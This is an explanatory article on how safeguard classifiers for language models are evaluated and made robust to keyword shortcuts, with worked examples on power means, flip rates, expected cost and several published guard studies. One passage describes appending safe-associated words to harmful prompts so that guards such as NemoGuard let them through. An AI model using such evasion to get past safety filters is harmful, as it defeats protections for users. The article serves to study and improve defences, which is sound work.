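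The lowest cell accuracy is also biased downward in small tests. If a guard's true accuracy is 80% in all four cells and each cell has 25 prompts, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 72% by chance alone. The bias grows with the number of cells, so a guard tested on many keywords will look worse than an identical guard tested on few.

A power mean is a compromise between the average and the minimum. For N results m₁ to m_N, it is

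M_p = ((1/N) × Σ m_s^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the lowest result. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, used p = −5 in a public competition for toxicity classifiers. For each of nine identity groups, the organizers computed the three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had proposed. They took the power mean of each AUC across the groups and combined the results:

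score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × (M₋₅ of subgroup AUC + M₋₅ of BPSN AUC + M₋₅ of BNSP AUC)

If a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.60 for the ninth, the ordinary average is 0.91, the power mean is 0.83 and the minimum is 0.60. The power mean gives the weak group extra weight but still counts the others. The weak group has less effect as the list grows. With 49 keywords at 0.95 and one at 0.60, the power mean is 0.92. A tester who applied the formula to a long list of guard keywords could miss a serious weakness on one of them, and adding easy keywords would raise the score.

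Jigsaw's formula also contains a preference that is easy to overlook. The grading code for the competition in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions for testing AI agents, rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before it computes the AUCs. An AUC for yes-or-no verdicts is just the average of the share of harmful texts flagged and the share of safe texts passed. This makes the score depend on a threshold of 0.5, which AUC normally avoids, but it also makes the formula easy to apply to the invented guards:

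| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC (both cells with the keyword) | 94 | 79 | 80 |
| BPSN AUC (both conflicting cells) | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| BNSP AUC (both congruent cells) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 80 |
| Overall AUC on the new data | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80 |
| Combined score | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80 |

There is only one keyword here, so the power mean has no effect. Guard A still beats Guard B by almost four points. Safe texts with the keyword enter two of the three keyword AUCs, while harmful texts without it enter only one, so the error rate on the safe texts counts twice as much. This weighting suits a competition about comments wrongly flagged for mentioning a group of people. A guard may need the opposite weighting, because missing a harmful request in innocuous words could be the more serious failure.

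Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw themselves warn that "single metrics are likely to obfuscate essential information" about bias. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate-speech dataset, uses the same power mean to combine results across ten groups but reports the three AUCs separately, so a reader can still see which kind of comparison went wrong.

### Counting changed verdicts

The accuracies in the four cells limit the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change with the keyword, to a range but don't determine its exact value. Suppose the harmful texts form 100 pairs, each with one version that contains the keyword and one that doesn't. Guard A flags 98 of the versions with the keyword and 60 of those without it, so its verdict changes in between 38 and 42 pairs. For safe pairs, the range is 9 to 11. Averaged over both labels, the flip rate is between 23.5% and 26.5%. Guard B's overall flip rate has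 the same range, but most of its flips are among the safe pairs.

Guard C could have any flip rate from 0% to 40%. It makes 20 errors per 100 texts both with and without the keyword, and these may fall on the same 20 pairs or on 40 different ones. In the second case the keyword changes 40 verdicts, half of them for the better, so the accuracy stays the same. The flip rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the cells. Reporting it separately for harmful and safe texts also shows the difference between Guards A and B.

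In real data, a guard's flip rate can differ sharply from what its average performance suggests. When Tasawong and colleagues appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from ORBench, WildGuard missed 20 and NemoGuard missed 135. Judging by their recall on ORBench, the guards already missed about 5 and 40 of these prompts without the added words. The additions therefore flipped at least 15 of WildGuard's verdicts and 95 of NemoGuard's from "harmful" to "safe", or about 2% and 14% of the prompts. Random words might also have caused some of those flips, and each guard received words from its own list.

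A guard that flags everything never changes its verdict, so a low flip rate doesn't show that a guard is accurate. The measure Taori and colleagues used in their video tests avoids this problem by counting a frame as correct only if the classifier is right about every frame in a short stretch around it. For guards, a prompt would count as correct only if the guard is right about every version of it. Guards A and B would score between 73.5% and 75%, Guard C between 60% and 80%, and a guard that flags everything 50%.

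### Four numbers for every mix

Each of the three guards wins on at least one summary:

| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80 |
| Drop (lower is better) | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Effective robustness, with the invented trend | 2.8 | 2.8 | 15 |
| F1 on the new data | 85.6 | 87.6 | 80 |
| Worst-cell score | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Jigsaw's formula | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80 |

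The disagreement comes largely from how much each summary counts each cell. Let π be the share of texts that are harmful, h the share of harmful texts that contain the keyword, and s the share of safe texts that contain it. If a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies in the order of the first table, then accuracy on any dataset is

accuracy = π × [h × a₁ + (1 − h) × a₂] + (1 − π) × [s × a₃ + (1 − s) × a₄]

a₁ to a₄ describe the guard, and π, h and s describe the data. As long as the guard's accuracy within each cell stays fixed, a₁ to a₄ are enough to calculate its accuracy under any keyword shift. An average on one dataset uses the same formula, with π, h and s set by the choice of dataset, often without the person choosing it realizing.

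One average gives an equation with four unknowns, so a tester can't tell from it whether a guard resembles A or B. The tester would need averages from four datasets with suitably different mixes or, with much less work, one dataset with the keywords marked.

By the same formula, two guards can be compared without a summary score if one is at least as accurate as the other in all four cells, because it then does at least as well under every mix. If each guard is better in some cell, which one is better overall depends on the mix, so any score that ranks them relies on an assumption about the data.

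Cell accuracies do change in practice, as WildGuard's very different false positive rates on XSTest and PHTest showed. A cell's accuracy is an average over many kinds of text, so a change of topic or phrasing can alter it while π, h and s stay the same. The number of cells also grows quickly if testers track each keyword separately. Ten keywords that can each be present or absent, with two labels, make 2,048 cells, most of which would be empty in any test of practical size. Testers therefore have to group keywords, and the quality of the result depends on how well they group them.

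### Averaging over datasets

Published comparisons of guards seldom report cells. They usually average over several benchmarks, and even that involves choices that affect the ranking.

One way to combine the results is to pool all the prompts, and another is to give each dataset equal weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, compares the same two methods for classes, using a classifier that gets 80 of 100 cases right. Its pooled recall is 80%, but its average recall over the three classes is 74.4%, because recall in one class is only 50%. The equal-weight average makes the weakness easier to notice, but the guide adds that readers still need the result for each class to locate the errors.

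Another choice is whether to average F1 scores or to average recall and precision first and compute F1 from those averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found researchers using the same name for both methods. They wrote about averages over classes, but the algebra also applies to datasets. Suppose a guard has 100% recall and 20% precision on one dataset and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 33% on each, so the mean F1 is 33%. But its average recall and average precision are both 60%, which gives an F1 of 60%.

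The F1 of the averages is never lower than the mean of the F1s. Opitz and Burst show that the gap can approach 50 points when a classifier errs in opposite directions on different parts of the data, and that the two methods can rank classifiers in opposite orders. They recommend averaging the F1s and say researchers should at least state which method they used.

The main results table in Tasawong and colleagues' paper appears to mix the two calculations. The table here compares the paper's "average F1" column with the result of each calculation, using the paper's recall, precision and F1 values. The two Aegis models are safeguard models from NVIDIA.

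| Guard | Published average F1 | Mean of the six F1s | F1 of average recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 79.6 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| NemoGuard | 78.6 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 73.6 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 69.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The published figures for WildGuard, LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma match the last column, and those for the other three guards match the column before it. WildGuard therefore leads by one point in the published figures. Using either method for every guard puts NemoGuard first. It leads LlamaGuard-3 by 1.1 points with the mean of the F1s, and WildGuard by 0.5 points with the other method.

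Two individual F1 scores in the paper are also inconsistent with the recall and precision beside them. Aegis-Permissive's F1 on XSTest should be 78.4, not 81.3, and Aegis-Defensive's on JailbreakBench should be 79.7, not 81.7. Correcting them doesn't change the order. None of this affects the paper's keyword experiments, but it shows that a one-point lead in an average can mean little.

The choice of datasets matters far more than the method of averaging. Splitting the same six benchmarks into two groups of three gives these mean F1 scores:

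| Datasets averaged | WildGuard | NemoGuard | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 77.4 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, XSTest | 84.7 | 81.7 | 73.1 |
| ORBench, OpenAIMod, JailbreakBench | 70.2 | 75.5 | 82.0 |

Each guard comes first in one row. WildGuard's lead in the second row is expected because WildGuardTest comes from the same source as its training data and XSTest's safe prompts have a similar share of its safe-associated words.

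Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* bases its headline figure on the three datasets in that row. The company ran guards from several developers on 7,232 prompts and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 of the prompts, would not dominate. It ran the comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes several of the guards tested, but says it did the analysis independently. Nothing in the published method suggests otherwise. Readers should still know about the partnership, because the choice of three datasets can decide which guard comes first.

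Equal weights don't give the three datasets equal influence, either. Only about 7% of the prompts in this version of ToxicChat are toxic, while about 44% are harmful in the other two sets. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on all three would have an F1 of 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on each of the others. If its false positive rate doubled on all three, its F1 would fall by 14 points on ToxicChat and by 3 on each of the others. The headline average is therefore especially sensitive to safe prompts wrongly flagged in ToxicChat.

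Ferrer argues that F1 scores from datasets with different shares of harmful texts shouldn't be compared, because changing the share in effect changes the measure. Averaging the scores has the same problem. To its credit, Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe prompts allowed, notes that F1 doesn't show where errors come from, and concludes that no single guard is best for every product.

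With fixed weights, a guard that never flags anything can even outscore one that detects attacks. Li and Liu rank prompt-injection guards by the unweighted average of their accuracy on harmless sentences with trigger words, ordinary harmless prompts and attacks. A guard that never flagged anything would score 100%, 100% and 0%, for an average of 66.7%. ProtectAIv2, the best of the existing open-source prompt guards in their comparison, averaged 63.8%, although it caught almost half of the attacks. If attacks counted for half of the score and the two kinds of harmless text for a quarter each, the guard that flags nothing would get 50% and ProtectAIv2 60%.

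### When one number is enough

Some decisions require a ranking. More than 3,000 teams entered Jigsaw's toxicity competition, according to its slides on Data Council's website, which is too many for the organizers to have picked winners by reading a table of results for each. A developer who saves a copy of a guard every few hours during training needs a rule for which one to keep. A buyer choosing between two guards, each better in some cell of the results table, is implicitly judging which errors matter more. A single score with stated weights at least lets others check that judgment.

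The best candidate for such a score is expected cost. Ferrer defines it as the average cost of a system's decisions. For a guard whose correct verdicts cost nothing, it is

expected cost = π × c_miss × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × c_block × false positive rate

Here c_miss is the cost of letting a harmful text through and c_block the cost of blocking a safe one. The operator can set π from the traffic they expect instead of from the test set. The US standards institute NIST uses expected cost in its regular evaluations of speaker and language recognition systems. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. The paper also advises against AUC when users receive a decision, as they do from a guard, because the threshold is then part of the system under test.

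Ferrer divides the result by that of the best system that gives every text the same verdict. A value above 1 means the operator would be better off without the guard, or with one that blocks everything. This check would have revealed the inactive guard in Li and Liu's ranking.

Expected cost distinguishes Guards A, B and C by the kind of error they make. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful. The keyword appears in 100 of the harmful prompts and 500 of the safe ones. The last two columns give the total cost, counting each wrongly blocked prompt as 1.

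| | Harmful prompts missed | Safe prompts blocked | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 42 | 143 | 185 | 563 |
| Guard B | 12 | 293 | 305 | 413 |
| Guard C | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 2,360 |
| No guard | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

If the two errors are equally bad, Guard A is only slightly better than no guard, and Guard B is worse than no guard. If a miss is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe prompt, Guard B is the best choice. Guard C, which had the best worst-cell score and no drop, is worse than no guard in both cases, because it blocks a fifth of all safe prompts and almost all prompts are safe.

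The weak point is setting the costs, because few operators could put a figure on a missed request for bomb-making instructions, and a missed insult would need a different one. Ferrer recommends setting costs together with experts in the task. But the operator doesn't always need an exact figure. Guard A misses 30 more harmful prompts than Guard B and blocks 150 fewer safe ones, so B is the better choice whenever a miss costs more than five times as much as a wrongly blocked prompt.

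An operator needs to set the mix of prompts as carefully as the weights for each kind of error. Ferrer's formula allows for a change in the share of harmful texts, but it treats recall and the false positive rate as fixed, and a keyword shift changes both. An operator can recalculate them from the four cells. If the chatbot becomes popular with programmers, and the number of safe prompts with the keyword rises from 500 to 1,500 while everything else stays the same, Guard A blocks 233 safe prompts and Guard B blocks 683. If a miss counts as 10 wrongly blocked prompts, the weighted totals are 653 for A and 803 for B, so the operator should switch to Guard A. Guard B would be the better choice only if a miss counted as more than 15 wrongly blocked prompts.

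## The trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness

An operator can switch guards when the mix of prompts changes, but a developer has to decide during training how much to let a guard rely on keywords. Keywords improve accuracy on data like the training set but reduce it when they become associated with the opposite label. Whether a guard loses in-distribution accuracy by ignoring keywords depends mostly on how well it can classify text without them.

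### Why following a keyword can pay

Suppose a safeguard model has two signals for each prompt, a keyword and an estimate based on the prompt's meaning. The keyword agrees with the true label in 90% of training prompts and the estimate agrees in 80%, and the two signals err independently.

| | Reading right | Reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword right | 72% | 18% |
| Keyword wrong | 8% | 2% |

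The keyword and the meaning of the prompt disagree on 26% of prompts, and the keyword is right in 18 out of 26 such cases. The best rule for in-distribution (ID) data is therefore to follow the keyword every time, which gives 90% accuracy. If the association reverses in new data, so that the keyword agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the same rule scores 10%. A guard that ignored the keyword and used only meaning would score 80% on both, which is 10 points lower on the ID data and 70 points higher on the reversed data.

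Now suppose the guard's reading improves to 95%. Going by meaning is then the best rule on familiar data too, and the trade-off vanishes.

With real text, a little of the trade-off would probably remain, because some prompts are harder to understand than others. For example, a classifier that uses meaning alone could be right on 98% of clear prompts, which make up 90% of the data, and on 68% of vague ones, giving 95% accuracy overall. The most accurate in-distribution rule would then use the keyword only for the vague prompts. It would score 97.2% on in-distribution data and 89.2% after the reversal, compared with 95% on both for meaning alone.

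The size of the shift matters as well. Let r be the percentage of new prompts in which the keyword agrees with the label, and go back to the guard whose reading is right 80% of the time. If it follows the keyword on a random share k of prompts and its reading on the rest, then

ID accuracy = 80 + 10k

OOD accuracy = 80 + (r − 80)k

When r is 10, each point of ID accuracy gained from the keyword lowers out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by seven points. When r is 85, each such point raises OOD accuracy by half a point. The keyword has become less reliable there too, but the guard that relies on it most would still score highest on a test with such data.

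Guards also differ in how well they interpret text, and better interpretation raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Across many guards, the two accuracies could therefore be positively or negatively correlated, depending on how the guards differ and how far the keyword has shifted.

### Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

Researchers have made such plots for many kinds of classifier. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that models fall close to a rising straight line across many datasets and shifts. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, describe this finding as a near-perfect linear correlation on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If the line always held, there would be no trade-off, because developers could pick the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to do best on shifted data too.

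Liang and colleagues tested whether in-distribution and OOD accuracy are linearly related when a feature correlates with the label in training, for example when most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. Three datasets had such a correlation, and in the other three some group of images was merely rare. The majority group typically made up 90% of the training data and half of the OOD test data.

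When the training data had a misleading link, the models' majority and minority accuracies fell on a curve. Over part of this curve, models that did better on the majority did steadily worse on the minority. This can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the majority makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on the majority and falls from 60% to 50% on the minority, ID accuracy rises from 87% to 90.5%, while OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%.

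When Liang and colleagues strengthened the link between the misleading feature and the class in a controlled experiment, the curve bent further, even though the number of images, the size of each class and the frequency of the feature stayed fixed. Without the link, the relationship was straight on the probit scale, so their result mainly limits where Miller and colleagues' finding applies rather than contradicting it.

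Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can turn negative. They colored images of handwritten digits so that color partly gave away the label, replaced some training labels with wrong ones, and trained a small network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when more were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

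They repeated the test with over 400 models on satellite images in which region correlated with the label. They applied label noise with a probability of one half, which is probably far more than a moderation dataset contains. The relationship between in-distribution accuracy and robustness was negative only among models that had memorized the noisy labels. It was positive but weaker when training ended before that point, and it was also positive when the labels were clean. A misleading feature was therefore not enough by itself to make the relationship negative. Li and Liu trained InjecGuard for three passes over the data, and a guard trained so briefly may never memorize all its wrong labels.

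Sanyal and colleagues also cite Teney and colleagues for evidence that the positive relationship holds in most datasets and settings but not all, and for a simple example in which adding misleading features affects ID and OOD error differently.

Liang and Sanyal and their colleagues used only images in their experiments on real data, so their results don't establish which pattern guards follow. The results do show that a rising line is weak evidence of robustness to keyword shifts. The line may rise because the better models understand the task better, or because the shortcut still works on the new data, as in the example where r is 85.

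The trade-off affects effective robustness, which is the OOD accuracy above what a fitted trend predicts from ID accuracy. Suppose a set of guards differ only in how much they rely on a keyword, their reading of the text is right 80% of the time, and the keyword's association with the label reverses in the OOD data. The guard that ignores the keyword scores 80% on both datasets, while the one that always follows it scores 90% ID and 10% OOD. Both lie exactly on the falling trend, so both have an effective robustness of zero, although most operators would much prefer the first. A guard that ignores the keyword and reads correctly 85% of the time scores 85% on both datasets. The trend predicts an OOD accuracy of 45% for it, so its effective robustness is 40 points. Effective robustness therefore identifies guards that escape the trade-off, but it is no higher for guards at the safer end of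 it.

Fitting a straight line to a curve is also a problem, because ordinary models will lie above the line in some places and below it in others. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority before choosing a model. For guards, this would mean plotting accuracy on congruent examples against accuracy on conflicting ones.

Some researchers estimate OOD accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree on the new data. Liang and colleagues also found that this method overestimates accuracy when the models have learned a misleading link, because they then make the same mistakes. Two guards that follow the same reversed keyword would agree on every prompt and be wrong about 90% of them.

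### Discounting keywords in a trained guard

The most direct evidence on safeguard models comes from an experiment in which Tasawong and colleagues reduced WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. They used a method called counterfactual inference:

1. Run the guard on the prompt and record its logits, f(X).
2. Shuffle the prompt's words, which is meant to destroy the meaning and keep the keywords, and run the guard again to get f(do(X)).
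3. Subtract part of the second result from the first.

The corrected output is

f_CFI(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(do(X))

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ is a weight based on the prompt's keyword ratio. Tasawong and colleagues corrected for harm-associated and safe-associated words separately, each time setting λ to zero for the other kind.

Suppose a guard's score is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", and the guard flags any prompt that scores above 0. "How do I kill a Python process?" scores 1 as written and 3 when shuffled. With α at 0.8 and λ at 0.5, its corrected score is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so the guard correctly lets it through. "How do I kill a person?" scores 4 as written and 3 when shuffled, so its corrected score is 2.8 and it stays blocked. But a vaguely worded harmful prompt with the same scores as the Python question would also get through.

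The averages over six test sets show the same exchange:

| Strength (α) | Harm-associated words discounted: recall / precision / F1 | Safe-associated words discounted: recall / precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6 / 69.2 / 79.6 | 93.6 / 69.2 / 79.6 |
| 0.2 | 93.0 / 70.4 / 80.1 | 94.1 / 68.6 / 79.3 |
| 0.4 | 92.2 / 71.5 / 80.5 | 94.3 / 67.8 / 78.9 |
| 0.6 | 90.9 / 72.7 / 80.8 | 94.6 / 67.0 / 78.4 |
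| 0.8 | 89.1 / 73.9 / 80.8 | 94.8 / 66.1 / 77.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.3 / 75.0 / 80.2 | 95.0 / 65.1 / 77.2 |

Discounting harm-associated words at a strength of 0.8 raises precision by 4.7 points and lowers recall by 4.5, so the guard would miss 109 out of 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 64. F1 rises by only 1.2 points. Discounting safe-associated words raises recall a little, lowers precision by more, and makes F1 worse at every step.

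Tasawong and colleagues rightly describe this as a trade-off, but it is between missed harm and wrongly blocked text. We can't tell from these figures whether there is a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because they average WildGuardTest, which comes from the same source as WildGuard's training data, with five test sets from elsewhere. The average could be the same whether the correction made the guard worse on WildGuardTest and better on the other five, or had the same effect on all six. Separate results for WildGuardTest would show which happened.

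It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from keywords. Lowering the scores of many prompts is similar to raising the threshold, which also trades recall for precision. To show that it does more than shift the threshold, the correction would have to achieve higher precision than the uncorrected guard at the same recall. Shuffling is an imperfect way to isolate keywords. Most people could guess what "person kill how a I do" means, and a guard may recover some of the meaning too, in which case the method subtracts that along with the shortcut.

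### Older evidence from toxicity classifiers

The trade-off is easier to see on CivilComments because researchers report both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. The dataset is part of WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. When Li and colleagues trained a standard text classifier on it from scratch, accuracy was 90.6% on average but only 53.3% in the worst group.

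They also tried three existing remedies:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Draw toxic and non-toxic comments equally often | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Train twice, with more weight on hard examples the second time | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Use a deliberately biased model to choose what a second one should focus on | 87.9% | 49.4% |

Balancing the labels raised worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points and lowered average accuracy by only half a point. The last method did worse on both measures. Li and colleagues chose settings by in-distribution accuracy, without looking at the groups, because developers seldom know which shift they will face. The methods might have done better if the shift had been known.

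Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, targeted bias linked to particular words. They used about 86,000 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or neither. A standard classifier labelled 94.2% of the test tweets correctly, but it wrongly flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets containing swear words and 10.2% of harmless tweets containing neutral identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

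Zhou and colleagues' first remedy starts with a simple model whose only input is how often listed words occur. They train the full classifier together with this model, so that the classifier gains little from learning the same words again, and then discard the simple model. When the list contained swear words, false positives on harmless tweets with swear words dropped sharply. However, accuracy on the whole test set also dropped, to 89.7%, and the classifier wrongly flagged more of the harmless tweets with neutral identity terms (14.0%). Performance was competitive again when they put the simple model back, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy had come from the swear words.

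So the keywords in this dataset carried information that the classifier couldn't replace by interpreting the tweets better, as in the first situation in the two-signal example.

The second remedy was to filter the training data. Zhou and colleagues kept the third of the tweets that were hard for a model to classify or on which its predictions were inconsistent during training. Accuracy held up, and false positives on neutral identity terms fell, but swear words remained almost as much of a problem.

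Swear words correlated more strongly with toxicity among the tweets that the model found easy (0.77) than in the full data (0.67). Unexpectedly, a classifier trained on only the easy tweets flagged fewer harmless tweets with swear words, though it was also weaker overall. A developer who weakens an association in the data therefore can't assume that the model will rely on it less, and has to test the model.

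Part of the measured loss of in-distribution accuracy may not be real. Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors in the test set, and some seemed to result from annotators reacting to a word. If annotators mark a harmless tweet as toxic because it contains a swear word, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Because an in-distribution test set tends to contain the same kinds of labeling errors as the training data, it can overstate how much accuracy a classifier loses when a developer removes a shortcut.

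For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets in African American English that were labeled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. They relabeled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged its translation harmless. The classifier retrained on the new labels associated the dialect with toxicity less strongly, and they concluded that relabeling worked better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. They offer this only as a proof of concept, since the new labels depend on a machine translation and another classifier's judgment.

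### Adding harmless sentences with trigger words

More recent work on guards reports gains in robustness with little or no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Li and Liu trained InjecGuard on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 prompt injections, then looked for single tokens that it flagged as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch.

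| Version of InjecGuard | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra generated texts | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus the 1,000 harmless sentences | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| A standard shortcut remedy in place of the sentences | 86.7% | – | 65.5% |

The 435 extra texts put prompt injections into underrepresented formats such as emails and CSV files. They helped the guard catch more attacks but also made it flag more harmless sentences with trigger words, so reducing one error increased the other. Adding the 1,000 harmless sentences then improved all three figures. The standard remedy did almost as well on NotInject but let through 34.5% of attacks instead of 22.6%.

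Retraining from scratch was important. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing guard on the new data, its score on NotInject rose to only 68.1%. Retraining a much larger guard from scratch may be too expensive for its developer.

The gain on NotInject is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject sentences, using the same prompt template. InjecGuard may have learned what this generator's harmless sentences look like, which would make NotInject closer to an in-distribution test for InjecGuard than for its competitors. The 4.4-point rise on ordinary prompts from other sources is better evidence that the method generalizes.

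Li and Liu don't report results on held-out data from InjecGuard's own training sources, so a loss there wouldn't appear in the table. The table also doesn't show whether attacks that contain trigger words became easier to miss. The overall catch rate didn't fall, but a gain on other attacks could have offset a loss on these.

### Training on paraphrases

A guard that judges meaning should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guards to do this for chatbot responses, using a method that needs no human labels. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rewrote each response several times and then removed the rewrites it judged to have a different meaning. The guard scored the remaining versions, and training moved their scores toward a shared target.

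Using the mean score as the target made verdicts more consistent but pushed them toward "safe", and accuracy fell by 0.7 points for the larger guards. Pinneri and Louizos therefore based the target on how the scores are spread. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores, close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th.

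The table gives results for the larger version of each guard, with accuracy measured on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |

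The three smaller guards also became more consistent. Two of them gained accuracy, and the small Granite Guardian lost 0.1 points.

A response counts as flipped if even one rewrite changes the verdict, so these flip rates don't measure the share of responses that a user would see change. The averages also give equal weight to responses that the guard first scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Before training, Llama Guard 3's flip rates for these three groups were 50%, 83% and 0.25%, so its overall rate would be far lower than 44.5% on a service where most responses are clearly safe. ShieldGemma became more consistent but was still wrong about half the time on BeaverTails.

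Pinneri and Louizos then tested styles that the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates fell for every guard on confidently unsafe responses, but rose for three of the six on confidently safe ones. Granite Guardian's rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Responses are grouped by each guard's own scores, so the groups before and after training may contain different responses.

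Some of the rewrites also changed the meaning. In one pair from the paper, "I cannot assist with that" becomes "Let's move on to another topic", and in another, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access". On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close in meaning, though precision passed 90% when Pinneri and Louizos kept only its most confident judgments. Training a guard to treat different statements alike could make it worse at drawing distinctions it needs.

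The experiment would be more informative about keywords if it had included pairs in which a small edit reverses the true label. A guard can become more consistent by relying less on individual words, including those that distinguish killing a process from killing a person. The accuracy gains suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but BeaverTails is a single benchmark, and the paper has no before-and-after comparison on data like each guard's original training data.

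### Scoring the text under each label

Generative classifiers go further and change what the model learns. A standard classifier learns the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of a text given a label, then picks the label under which the text is more probable. Li and colleagues did this with a language model by putting a label marker in front of each training text. The score for a label adds up over the words:

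log p(text | label) = Σ log p(word | earlier words, label)

Suppose "kill" is nine times as probable in a harmful prompt as in a safe one at the same point. It then adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the score for "harmful". If the later words "Python" and "process" are more probable in safe prompts and add 1.5 and 1.8 to the score for "safe", the total favors "safe" by 1.1 despite the keyword.

A standard classifier could learn the same weights, but Li and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most training examples, those examples contribute little to further training. On CivilComments, they found that the training signal from the majority of comments quickly faded for the standard classifier but stayed strong for the generative one.

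Li and colleagues' generative classifier reached 61.4% accuracy in the worst group, the best result of any method they tried, but only 79.8% on average. Compared with a standard classifier of the same size and design, it gained 25.7 points in the worst group and lost 11.6 on average. The best standard training run reached 53.3% in the worst group and 90.6% on average, so the generative classifier gained 8.1 points and lost 10.8 against it. If accuracy outside the worst group is close to the average, comments from that group would have to make up about 57% of the traffic for the generative classifier to make fewer errors than that run. Li and colleagues count the result as effective robustness because OOD accuracy was higher than expected from the trend for standard classifiers, but an operator would still lose a lot of average accuracy.

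On three of Li and colleagues' four image benchmarks, the generative classifier did better on both ID and worst-group or OOD data, so the method doesn't inherently reduce ID accuracy. Their simulation helps explain the difference. They gave two simple classifiers a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and a core feature that could separate the classes perfectly alone. The generative classifier soon ignored the shortcut, while the standard one needed thousands of examples to stop relying on it heavily. When they made the core feature much noisier, the generative classifier did worse on both ID and shifted data. As in the two-signal example, the outcome depended on how reliable the better signal was.

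Lek and colleagues brought the idea to safeguard models with LLaDA-Guard. It uses a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text and doesn't have to write from left to right. The guard hides about 15% of the words in a prompt and measures how well it can restore them if the prompt is assumed to be safe, and again if it is assumed to be unsafe. It repeats this with three random selections of words and compares the averages:

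s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The guard flags the text if s is above 0. It was trained on 40,000 examples from WildGuard's training data and Aegis 2.0. Training pushed the two scores apart in the right direction and rewarded the model for correctly restoring the words under the true label.

On six test sets outside its training data, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.91%, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.83%. LLaDA-Guard also let through more of the harmless but alarming prompts in PHTest, 87.9% compared with WildGuard's 77.0%. WildGuard did better on XSTest, with an F1 of 94.6% compared with LLaDA-Guard's 88.8%. The two guards were trained on different data, so neither gap can be attributed to the generative method alone.

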